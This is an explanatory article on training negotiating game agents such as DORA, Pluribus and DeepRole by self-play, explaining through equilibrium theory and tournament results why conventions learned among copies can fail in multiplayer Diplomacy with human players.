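# Training negotiating agents by self-play without human feedback, and why habits learned from AI opponents fail with people

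## Negotiation games and training without human feedback

In self-play, a program plays a game against current or past copies of itself and learns from the results, so nobody has to rate its moves. This method has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. Researchers have also tried it on games of bargaining and alliance, where the results are harder to interpret.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used self-play to train an agent called DORA for the board game Diplomacy without human games. DORA beat top players by a wide margin over 26 games of a two-player version. The team used the same method to train a separate DORA for the full seven-player game. A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a tournament in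 which a retrained seven-player DORA played 50 games, each with six people ranging from beginners to experts. DORA averaged 13% of the score, with a standard error of 3 points, while an even share among seven players is 14.3%. The same method had therefore produced an agent that beat top players in the two-player version and one that was roughly average in the seven-player version, although both versions have the same map, orders and winning condition.

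### Agreements that nothing enforces

Two chess players have nothing to bargain over, because whatever one gains the other loses. With more players, two can both gain at the expense of a third, even if the total prize is fixed. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes Diplomacy as a zero-sum game whose players must still negotiate coalitions to further their own plans or block someone else's. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, call cooperation "almost essential" to victory, although only one player can win. They see the same mixture of shared and opposed interests in business negotiations, politics and traffic.

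Such a game involves a lot of negotiation because nothing enforces the deals. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *No Press Diplomacy* that players can lie to and betray one another. A promise matters mostly because the same players will meet again next turn, and a player may then need the help of someone they betrayed. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped Meta develop its Diplomacy agent Cicero, discusses this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers. He explains that lying works only if a player does it sparingly, since each lie makes the other side less willing to trust them later.

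Zijlstra also recalls a game without messages in which he played Austria and another Meta agent, Diplodocus, played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early on, which players often read as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly gave his units defensive support that they did not need. He took this as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate and left himself a little open. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack, which the rules allowed.

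### The rules of Diplomacy

Each of the seven players controls one European power of the early twentieth century: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. A player starts with three or four centres and one unit (an army or a fleet) for each, and wins by holding 18 centres, a majority.

A game year has a spring move and a fall move, with retreats after each, and then a winter adjustment. In winter a unit that stands on another power's centre captures it. A player with more centres than units may then build units, and a player with fewer must disband units. Players can also agree to a draw, and experienced players often do after joining forces to hold the leader below 18 centres.

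On a move turn, all players secretly write one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, help carry an army across water, or support another unit. Every unit has the same strength, so an attacker needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move, to push out a lone defender. For example, an army in Marseille can support an army moving from Paris to Burgundy, because Marseille also borders Burgundy. A unit can support any player's units, which makes alliances worth having. If Italy holds Marseille and France holds Paris, France can take a defended Burgundy only if Italy writes exactly the matching order, and France doesn't find out whether Italy did so until the turn is over. An attack on the supporting unit cancels its support.

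A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, and a player may control many units, so the possible combinations of orders for one player on one turn often exceed 10 to the power 20. A program cannot list them all, so it has to learn which few to consider.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes the full version of Diplomacy, in which players can exchange private messages before they submit their orders. No-press Diplomacy removes the messages, so players signal only through their moves. For example, a player can propose an alliance with a support order. On websites that accept invalid orders, players can also signal with impossible ones. Russia might order its army in St Petersburg to "support" an English army in Paris on its way to London, as a hint to France that it should attack England.

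Paquette and colleagues compared human games played with and without private messages. The share of support orders that went to another player's unit was almost the same without messages (14.7%) as with them (14.4%), but the share of those orders that decided whether a move or a defence succeeded rose from 7.7% without messages to 23.6% with them. This fits the obvious explanation that allies who can talk find it easier to coordinate their orders, though the two formats may also attract different players. Most of the early research with learning agents still used the game without messages, known as no-press, because it poses the problem of cooperation without that of language.

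### Scores and the one-against-six test

A player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole score. For games that end in a draw, the researchers named above mostly use the sum-of-squares score. If player i holds C_i centres, then

score of player i = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + ... + C_7²).

If a game ends with one player on 10 centres and the other six on 4 each, the leader's square is 100 and the other squares add up to 6 × 16 = 96. The leader therefore scores 100/196, or about 51%, and each of the others scores about 8%. If scores were proportional to centres, the leader would get only 10/34, or about 29%.

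Scoring by squares also means that a leader who stays loyal to a neighbour gives up score. If the leader takes one more centre from the neighbour, the centre counts become 11, 3 and five 4s, and the leader's score rises to 121/210, about 58%. The neighbour's score drops from 8% to 4%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the leader's gain comes out of the other players' shares, mostly the neighbour's.

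*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced a harness in which language models play the full game with messages, and it uses a different score. This score adds up the last year in which a model was still in the game, its number of centres and a bonus for an early win, so the results can't be compared with sum-of-squares percentages.

To compare two agents, researchers commonly seat one copy of agent A with six copies of agent B and average A's score over many games. If A and B are equally good, A should get one seventh, or about 14.3%. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues ran this test with two older agents, DipNet and SearchBot. Paquette and colleagues had trained DipNet to copy human moves, and Gray and colleagues had built SearchBot by adding a one-turn search to a similar model. One SearchBot scored 49.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six SearchBots, so SearchBot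 is clearly stronger by both measures.

A can fall short of 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when it plays with six Bs, while B also falls short when it plays with six As. In that case, neither agent is simply stronger. More likely, each plays well with copies of itself, because the copies understand one another's signals, and badly as the outsider. A result in one direction is therefore weak evidence of general strength.

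The test is still in use. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model for no-press Diplomacy and tested it against six copies of DipNet, an imitation agent from 2019. It scored 29.4%, about twice the even share of one-seventh, while the same system scored 9.9% before fine-tuning. These results don't show how well the model would do with people.

The same 14.3% is the benchmark when one agent plays against six people. Fifty games leave a wide margin of error, so DORA's 13% could easily belong to an agent slightly above or slightly below average. The seven powers also have unequal chances of winning. In the archive of Paquette and colleagues, Turkey won 7.2% of games outright and Italy 3.6%, so a fair test has to spread the agent's games across all seven.

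### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The robot tries different actions without being shown how to do the task, and a learning rule makes the actions that led to reward more probable. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

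Self-play applies this to games by filling the other seats with copies of the learner. For Diplomacy, a simple version goes like this:

1. Start with a network that takes in the board and puts out probabilities for orders. Its settings are random, so its first games are nonsense.
2. Seat a copy in each of the seven places and play a game.
3. Score every copy by the rules of the game.
4. Adjust the network so that orders which led to better results than expected become more probable, and the others less.
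5. Put the adjusted network in all seven seats and return to step 2, a very large number of times.

Paquette and colleagues ran such a loop in 2019, but their network started from human games instead of random settings. The reward was the average of two amounts. The first was one point for each centre won, minus one point for each centre lost. The second was a share of 34 points awarded at the end of the game, which all went to an outright winner or, in a draw, were divided among all players in proportion to their centres. A computer can calculate both amounts from the board.

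The learner's opponents change whenever it does, and its expectations of them come only from playing them. In Go this does little harm. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of the developers of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, says that during 40 days of self-play the program found the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for openings of its own. A Go player can drop a human habit if the new move is better, because the opponent does not have to go along with it, but in Diplomacy a new move can require an ally's cooperation.

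### Where the training signal comes from

Human feedback means ratings, preferences or rewards that people give to an agent's behaviour. Chatbot developers use it widely. A person reads two answers and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a second model that supplies the chatbot's reward. For a negotiating agent, a person might read two offers and pick the fairer one. Collecting this feedback is slow when games are long. The 2022 tournament needed a five-minute limit on turns to keep each game to a few hours.

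Records of games between people show what people do in a given position, which self-play cannot, but they contain no judgments of the agent's own actions. Paquette and colleagues gathered 156,468 human games of Diplomacy, of which 33,279 were no-press games on the standard map. The players were trying to win and never judged a program. Gray and colleagues trained on 46,148 of these games, all from one website, and learned only from the moves of players with above-average results.

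Games among programs need neither judges nor archives, only the rules and computing power. DORA learned in this way.

Training "without human feedback" can therefore still involve considerable human influence, and many systems mix their sources. To train DipLLM, Xu and colleagues generated games with DipNet, which imitates human play. A search procedure then estimated the value of the available moves, with a penalty for departing from DipNet's choices, and the language model learned from the result. No person rated the moves, but human habits shaped both the games and the search. Human habits also enter earlier, because language models are first trained on large amounts of human text, even when their later training uses only game results. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines two runs that trained language models by reinforcement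 learning on Diplomacy with messages. One run improved the model's play and the other did not.

### Best response, equilibrium, convention, imitation policy

A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed set of opponents. If France leaves its German border empty every spring, Germany's best response is to march in. A plan can therefore be excellent against people just because of how they happen to behave. Zijlstra describes Diplodocus, playing as Germany, opening with fleets, which cannot protect the country's weak western front. France could have punished this, but most French players did not, because a Germany full of fleets did not look like a threat.

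An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two allies both want Burgundy captured. If one attacks from Paris and the other supports the attack from Marseille, neither can do better by changing only its own order.

The opposite arrangement, in which Marseille attacks and Paris supports, can be just as stable. A *convention* is one of several ways to coordinate that would work, and it works only if the others follow it too. An agent that has learned to always attack from Paris will fail with a partner who expects to attack from Marseille, though each would do well with a copy of itself. Language is the clearest example of a convention, and Bakhtin and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that agents trained from scratch with a free channel for messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

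An *imitation policy* is a model trained to predict the moves people made in recorded games. This kind of training is also called behavioural cloning. Given the board and the orders a player had already written that turn, DipNet correctly predicted the player's next order 61.3% of the time. Imitation policies learn human conventions along with human mistakes, and they usually play somewhat worse than the people they copy, as researchers have found in chess, Go and Diplomacy.

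## When self-play alone is enough

Anyone training an agent for a new game must decide early whether to collect records of human play. Archives as large as the one for Diplomacy are rare, so doing without them would be convenient. Training without human data is safe in some games, because self-play can find a strategy with a mathematical guarantee against every possible opponent. Games of bargaining and alliance have no such guarantee. Still, self-play alone has worked with people in a few games with more than two players, and the reasons it worked there help in judging whether it will work in a new game.

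### The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. The second player gets −u(x, y). Suppose x* and y* form an equilibrium, and let v = u(x*, y*) be the first player's payoff there.

1. The second player cannot gain by switching from y* to another strategy y, because x* and y* form an equilibrium.
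2. Whatever the first player loses, the second player gains. If the switch to y pushed the first player below v, the second player would have gained by it, which step 1 rules out.
3. Therefore u(x*, y) ≥ v for every y.

This holds for any strategy y, so x* earns at least v against a champion, a beginner or another program. In his minimax theorem of 1928, John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium if players may choose between moves at random. One seat can be better than the other, which would make v negative for the player in the worse seat. But if the players take turns in each seat, the agent gets at least v in one and at least −v in the other, so it does not lose on average.

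Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use Rock-Paper-Scissors to explain equilibrium strategies. The equilibrium strategy is to pick each move at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays Rock. In more complex games, people make mistakes that lower their expected score against an equilibrium strategy, so an agent that plays one can beat them without knowing anything about them.

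Equilibrium strategies from separate training runs are also interchangeable. Suppose a second run finds strategies x′ and y′ with value v′. The first run's x* earns at least v against y′, and y′ holds every opponent to at most v′, so v cannot exceed v′. Swapping the runs shows that v′ cannot exceed v. The two values are therefore equal, so it does not matter which equilibrium the trainer finds.

### Reaching an equilibrium

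The guarantee covers only a true equilibrium, and self-play does not always reach one. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a learner that always switches to the best reply to its latest copy cycles endlessly from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. Averaged over time, though, it plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium.

Many algorithms use this by tracking *regret*, which is how much more per game a player would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight. Suppose both copies have reduced their regret to a small number ε. Call their average strategies X and Y, and the first player's average payoff w. The first player would have earned at least v by playing x* throughout, so w ≥ v − ε. Because the second player's regret is also ε, no fixed strategy y would have held the first player's average more than ε below w, so u(X, y) ≥ w − ε. Therefore u(X, y) ≥ v − 2ε for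 every y. The average strategy is almost as safe as a true equilibrium, and longer training shrinks the gap.

In large games, trainers have to use approximations that can stop well short of an equilibrium. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, programs beat top players who later learned to beat them. (Dota 2 has two teams of five, but it counts as a two-player game because teammates have the same goal and can share all their information.) Brown and Sandholm suspect this happened because the training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even DORA, which beat top players at two-player Diplomacy, lost about 90% of its games to a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained only to beat it. Beating the best people is therefore weak evidence that an agent has reached an equilibrium.

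The guarantee is also about average results, so individual losses do not contradict it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that won 946 of 1,147 rated games in an online strategy game. The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the game's community regards as the best of all time.

### Where the proof breaks

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, use a small voting game to show how self-play can fail once there is a third player. Each of three players picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1, so the payoffs always sum to zero. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, since anyone who switches alone ends up in the minority. Everyone picking 1 is an equilibrium for the same reason. Self-play may settle on 0, and if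 the agent then meets two people who always pick 1, it loses 1 in every game.

Step 2 of the proof fails here because an equilibrium only rules out gains from switching alone. An opponent who switches alone loses and the agent gains, much as in a two-player game, but if both opponents switch together, each gains 1/2 at the agent's expense. If the agent chooses at random, it still loses 1/2 per game on average against two people who always pick the same number as each other, and no strategy guarantees a better result.

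Ge and colleagues prove that an agent can be sure of an equal share in such games only if its opponents all use the same strategy, they don't adapt too freely, and the agent models how they play. Self-play from scratch doesn't give the agent a model of how people play. These are worst-case results, however, and a particular game may be much easier.

Self-play alone can fall short even with two players when both can gain from a deal. In the Nash demand game, two players divide 10 units. Each secretly writes down a demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 form an equilibrium, because asking for more breaks the deal and asking for less gives units away.

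Suppose self-play settles on demands of 7 from the first seat and 3 from the second. This could happen by accident. If the second-seat copy makes low demands early on, the first-seat copy earns more by raising its own, and a low demand then becomes the second seat's best response. The agent averages 5 across both seats, the most that two copies can get. Suppose it then meets a person who always asks for 5.

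| Agent's seat | Agent asks | Person asks | Sum | Agent gets | Person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The agent averages 1.5 and the person 2.5. An agent that asked for 5 in both seats would have averaged 5 with this person, but the training score can't show this difference because it is 5 for both agents. In a zero-sum game, whatever a person loses by departing from the equilibrium, the agent gains. Here, both can lose. When the agent sits first and the person demands 5 instead of 3, the person loses 3 units and the agent loses 7.

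The agent would do no better with a program from another run that had settled on 3 for the first seat and 7 for the second. Both would ask for 7 in one seating and get nothing, and both would ask for 3 in the other and get it, so each would again average 1.5.

### Would more computing power help?

Meta's Diplomacy team claims in two papers that self-play without human data is not guaranteed to work well with people in games involving cooperation, even with infinite computing power. The papers are *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Cicero, and Bakhtin and colleagues' paper on Diplodocus. A game in which self-play happens to work does not refute the claim, which is only that success isn't guaranteed. The claim is plainly right in the demand game, where the agent already gets the maximum with its copies, so a longer run has nothing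 left to improve.

The Diplodocus paper's reason is that there may be arbitrarily many conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few. The first part is easy to accept. In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm describe, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria, and players who each choose one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced. Diplomacy seems to have many equilibria too, since two separately trained versions of DORA did badly against each other.

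Self-play may find the convention people use when the rules single one out. If the trainer hid the seat number from the agent in the demand game, both copies would have to make the same demand, and 5 is the one that gives them the most. The agent would then suit the person in the example without having seen any human data. Changing the training can therefore sometimes solve a problem that adding computing power cannot. According to the Diplodocus paper, methods of this general kind had, as of 2022, shown some success in simplified settings but had not matched people in large cooperative games.

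People may also adapt to the agent. Someone who notices that it always asks for 7 in the first seat does better by asking for 3 than by insisting on 5, so the agent still gets its 7. This requires repeated games and a person willing to accept the smaller share. In Diplomacy, a person who finds one player hard to work with can turn to five others instead of adapting.

Results from simulated driving are more encouraging about scaling up self-play. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, without any human data, raising the number of training maps from 10 to 50,000 cut at-fault collisions in one of its tests from 46.2% to 4.9%. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate from 29.9% to 18.0%. One plausible reason varied training helped so much without human data is that drivers mostly share an interest in not crashing and the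 road settles much of who goes where, whereas less is settled in advance in a negotiation.

### Six-player poker

Six-player poker lacks the two-player guarantee. Brown and Sandholm still built Pluribus to beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and they used no human games.

Pluribus first worked out a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play. In each round of training, the program simulated a hand and then reviewed every decision one of the players had made. It calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done against the other copies' current strategies, and added the difference to a running total for that alternative. Actions with higher totals became more probable. To keep the game manageable, the program considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time and treated similar hands as identical.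 The training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

During play, Pluribus follows the blueprint for most of the first betting round and then searches for a better strategy. The search lets each opponent continue in one of four ways: the blueprint itself, or a version of it with more folding, more calling or more raising. A plan that works only against opponents who stick to the blueprint therefore scores badly, which probably helps against people.

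In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals, drawn each day from a group of 13. The professionals played 10,000 hands over 12 days for shares of $50,000. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of each hand) per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against players this strong. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

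Neither margin is much more than twice its standard error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But the first test put the agent in the harder position, as the only AI at a table of people. The professionals also kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study each player's habits, yet Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents, so they could have kept exploiting any weakness they found.

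Some of Pluribus's habits were unlike those of human players. It often opened a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, which poker players traditionally consider a mistake. Like a new opening in Go, such a bet can work without anyone's cooperation. The Cicero paper suggests that self-play may have been enough in poker because the game offers few chances to cooperate.

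MacQueen and Wright (2023) prove in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that self-play strategies hold up against new opponents if a game meets two conditions, at least approximately. First, the game must break down into separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players, in which the two players' payoffs add up to a fixed total. Second, any equilibrium of the whole game must also be an equilibrium within every pair.

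Their example shows why the second condition is needed. Two players attack each other while a third relaxes. If only one attacker turns on the third player, it gains nothing, because it loses to the other attacker whatever it wins from the third. But if both attackers turn on the third player, both gain, and the third player loses to both. The same situation arises in Diplomacy. Based on experiments with Leduc poker, a much smaller version of poker, MacQueen and Wright suggest that self-play in poker leads to strategies for which both conditions nearly hold. If that is also true of full-size poker, it would explain Pluribus's success better than the number of players does.

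### Avalon

Results from poker don't show whether self-play can produce a good teammate. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* with DeepRole, an agent that plays *The Resistance: Avalon*, a game of hidden teams. In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know each other, but only one Resistance player, Merlin, knows which team everyone is on.

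In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. If it passes, the people on the mission secretly choose whether it succeeds, and only Spies may choose failure. The Spies win after three failed missions. The Resistance wins after three successful ones, unless a Spy called the Assassin then correctly guesses who Merlin is. Merlin therefore has to help the Resistance without being obvious.

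DeepRole combines a regret-based search like Pluribus's with neural networks that estimate each side's chances. The team trained 45 networks, one for each stage of the game, working backwards from the end so that later networks could supply the estimates for earlier ones. During play, DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible ways to assign the roles. It raises the probability of assignments under which its own strategy would have produced the observed actions, and sets impossible assignments to zero. When a two-player mission fails, for example, it rules out every assignment in which neither player is a Spy.

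The first part of this calculation assumes that people act roughly as DeepRole would, an assumption that could fail. The second part, the logical deduction, does not depend on anyone's habits. In tests among programs, the version without this deduction was the weakest, although it also lacked another improvement.

Serrino and colleagues then put DeepRole on a popular Avalon website. Playing with four people, it won 60.0% of 80 games, while a human in the same position won 48.1%. Playing with four DeepRoles, a human won 38.8% of games, while a fifth DeepRole won 46.9%. DeepRole thus did better than the average human both among people and among copies of itself, whereas DORA's strong results in seven-player Diplomacy came only among copies of itself.

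The result among people is less certain than it looks. Spies win more often, and DeepRole was a Spy in 43 of those 80 games (54%), although only two of the five players in a game are Spies. Reweighting its results to the normal mix of roles lowers its win rate from 60.0% to about 57.8%. That leaves it about 10 percentage points ahead of a human, with a standard error of about 6. The people also knew which players were programs, and DeepRole neither wrote nor read chat messages, which are a large part of the game when people play it. Nobody measured how skilled these people were.

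### What Diplomacy has that poker and Avalon lack

Avalon involves a lot of cooperation, but the cards dealt at the start fix the teams. Teammates win or lose together, and nobody can gain by switching sides mid-game. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) converts versions of Avalon with up to six players into a zero-sum game and solves them. The main difficulty for players is finding out who their partners are, and the rules provide hard evidence about that.

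Alliances in Diplomacy aren't fixed, so a player depends on rivals who may attack next turn. The meaning of a friendly gesture depends on what players expect from each other, because no card makes it true or false. Poker has little of this, because a player can win a hand without help.

For a new game, a trainer can ask:

- **Are there exactly two sides with opposite interests?** If so, self-play can be enough, and the remaining problem is to get close to an equilibrium.
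- **Can several players gain by turning on another together?** An equilibrium offers no protection against this.
- **Does a good move depend on someone else making the matching choice?** Seating two separately trained agents together is a cheap check. If they do much worse than copies do, the game has conventions that clash. If they do well, people may still follow a different convention.
- **Do the rules single out one convention?** An even split may follow from the symmetry of a game, but the meaning of a word or a friendly order does not.
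- **How much does a misunderstanding cost?** One Avalon player grew exasperated with a DeepRole teammate that kept rejecting missions he knew to be free of Spies. The teammate was Merlin, hiding what it knew, and their side won anyway. In the demand game, a single mismatch can leave both players with nothing.

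## Training from scratch in Diplomacy

In no-press Diplomacy, researchers have started self-play both from a network that already imitates people, as Paquette and colleagues did with DipNet in 2019, and from one that knows nothing, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with DORA in 2021. Both teams then tested their agents in games with other programs, which showed how much of what an agent learns by playing copies of itself is useful with other players.

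### DipNet: imitation, then self-play

DipNet takes in the current board and the orders from the previous movement turn, which give some indication of who is allied with whom. It writes orders one unit at a time so later orders can fit earlier ones. After training it on human games, Paquette and colleagues ran the self-play loop for about 20,000 network updates.

They then ran one-against-six tests between the self-play version and the original imitator, with 1,000 games each way. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) later repeated the comparison in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, as did Gray and colleagues. The three teams scored the games differently, so the rows of this table can't be compared with each other, but the pattern is the same in each.

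| Test by | One self-play version among six imitators | One imitator among six self-play versions |
|---|---|---|
| Paquette and colleagues (outright wins only) | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Anthony and colleagues | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| Gray and colleagues | 18.9% | 6.7% |

Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 Diplodocus paper says that self-play made DipNet stronger among self-play agents and weaker among imitators of people. The table supports the first claim, since the imitator did badly among six self-play versions, but the second is doubtful. Among six DipNets, the self-play version got at least an even share in both of the later tests. It did slightly worse than the original DipNet only when a different imitator held the other six seats. It scored 10.5% to the original's 11.6% against Gray and colleagues' imitation model, a difference no larger than the standard error, and 15.3% to 16.3% against Anthony and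 colleagues' imitator. It is safer to say that self-play brought little or no gain among imitators. Paquette and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in rating between the two versions in a tournament that mixed many programs.

After self-play, DipNet gave a larger share of its support orders to other players' units, but fewer of those orders affected the outcome. In games among copies of the imitator, 7.4% of support orders went to another player's unit, and 10.2% of those decided whether a move or a defence succeeded. In games among copies of the self-play version, the figures were 9.1% and 5.3%. Support orders that decided the outcome for another player therefore fell from about 7.5 to 4.8 per thousand support orders. Paquette and colleagues concluded that the ability to coordinate support, learned from people, seemed to deteriorate during self-play.

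Anthony and colleagues used a better learning method but ran into the same problem. They also started from an imitator, but trained their agents on approximate best responses to earlier versions. Against six DipNets, the agents quickly passed an even share and then stopped improving. Against a mixture of 15 of the team's own finished agents, they kept improving throughout training. The later training therefore improved their play against one another but not against an imitator of people.

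### How DORA learns

DORA stands for "Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration". It has two neural networks that start with random weights. The value network estimates each player's final score from the board position. The proposal network generates candidate moves, each a complete set of orders for all of one player's units.

On each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

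1. It draws 250 moves for each player from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most probable ones as candidates.
2. It works out which board would follow from a given combination of moves, using the rules of the game, and has the value network estimate how good that board is for each player.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium for this one turn, with the candidates as the available moves.
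4. It searches for good moves that the proposal network missed. If it finds one, it adds the move to the candidates and computes the equilibrium again.
5. It draws each player's actual move from the equilibrium. One time in ten it picks a random candidate instead, so that the games stay varied.
6. It stores the board and the equilibrium, and later trains both networks on them.

**Regret matching** computes the equilibrium. Much as in the training of Pluribus, the program keeps a running total, for each candidate move, of how much better or worse that move would have done than the player's current mixture of moves. It simulates the same turn 256 times and updates the totals after each simulation. In the next simulation, a candidate's probability is proportional to its total, or zero if the total is negative. If three candidates have totals of 6, 2 and −3, their probabilities are 75%, 25% and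 0%.

**The double-oracle search** looks for good moves that the proposal network never suggests, which the program would otherwise never learn to play. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a two-player game in which their agent played France against a person playing Austria. France had an army in the Austrian province of Tyrolia, and the agent rated its position highly. Only two of Austria's more than 4 million legal moves would drive the army out and cut off its retreat to the east. Human players found these moves quickly, but the agent had considered neither.

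Testing random moves would almost never find such a reply, so DORA starts with a move that is already probable in the equilibrium, picks a random place on the map, and gives new orders to the player's units around it. It makes 1,000 of these variants and finds the one that scores best against the other players' equilibrium moves. If that variant improves the player's expected score by more than 4 percentage points, it becomes a candidate. This works because a small change to a good move is far more likely to be good than a random move is, and because units that need to act together are usually close together. In the two-player game, an agent trained with this search was rated 96 points higher than one trained without it, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 63% of games between them. Searching among random moves raised the rating by only 29 points.

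**The value update** turns the result of each turn into a lesson about the board that came before it:

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r(s) + γ Σ σ(a) V(f(s, a)) ]

Here s is the current board and V(s) is the estimate of its value. Each a is a combination of moves, one for each player, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium, and f(s, a) is the board it leads to. The sum is therefore the average value of the next board if everyone plays the equilibrium. The reward r(s) comes from the game's rules, γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

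Suppose the program's estimate of a board's value for France is 0.20. The equilibrium leads 60% of the time to a board worth 0.25 and 40% of the time to one worth 0.375, which averages 0.30. With no reward on this turn, γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21. Over many games, the final results affect the estimates for earlier and earlier boards.

The program adjusts the value network to reduce the squared difference between V(s) and the expression in square brackets. It also trains the proposal network to give each move the probability it had in the equilibrium. Seven players with 50 candidate moves each have about 780 billion possible combinations, so the program estimates the sum from a sample.

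Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this method, with a table in place of the networks and every legal move available, reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They have no such proof for seven players. When a turn has several equilibria, the formula doesn't favour any of them, so the value network learns the values of whichever one regret matching happened to reach, and later training builds on those values.

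### The two-player game

The two-player version, France against Austria, let the team test whether DORA could handle the huge number of possible moves when there were no alliances to deal with. Five of the best players on a popular Diplomacy website, including the one ranked first, played against DORA. They could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted.

DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, for 87% overall, with a standard error of 6 points. France is the harder side, winning only about a third of games between programs of similar strength.

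Some of that 87% was luck, because DORA chooses at random among several moves and the choice may turn out well or badly depending on what the opponent did. Suppose DORA plays one move 60% of the time and another 40%, and the opponent's move makes the first worth +2 and the second −3. DORA's average against that move is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so if it drew the first move, the whole +2 was luck. The team used DORA's value network to estimate this luck on every turn and subtracted it from the result. The correction lowered the overall score to 78%, still far above 50%, and the score as France to 66%.

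### Seven players

Training on the seven-player game took much more computation, because games were four to five times as long and each equilibrium took about three times as many operations. The team therefore used smaller networks and trained for a while before turning on the double-oracle search. The learning method and the reliance on self-play stayed the same.

The next table gives average sum-of-squares scores from games among programs, where an even share is 14.3%. SearchBot adds a one-turn search to a model of human play. The human-initialised agent is a variant of DORA whose training started from human games.

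| One copy of | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored more than an even share against six DipNets, so it can take advantage of weak players with human habits. But SearchBot scored more than twice as much as DORA against the same opponents. Against six SearchBots, DORA scored 11.0%, a little below an even share, with a standard error of 1.5 points. SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs, scoring 1.1%.

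Both agents therefore did worse as the outsider, but this pair of results is hard to interpret because the agents differ in their training method, their use of human games and probably their strength. DORA could be the stronger player and do only modestly worse among unfamiliar agents, or SearchBot could be good in general and play very badly only among DORAs. The difference in network design explains little. When the team rebuilt SearchBot with the type of network that DORA used, it scored 48.1% among six DipNets, almost the same as before, and 13.9% among six of the original SearchBots.

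The most informative result comes from playing DORA against a second DORA, trained with the same method but a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% (standard error 1.0 points) against six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% (standard error 0.7 points) against six copies of the first.

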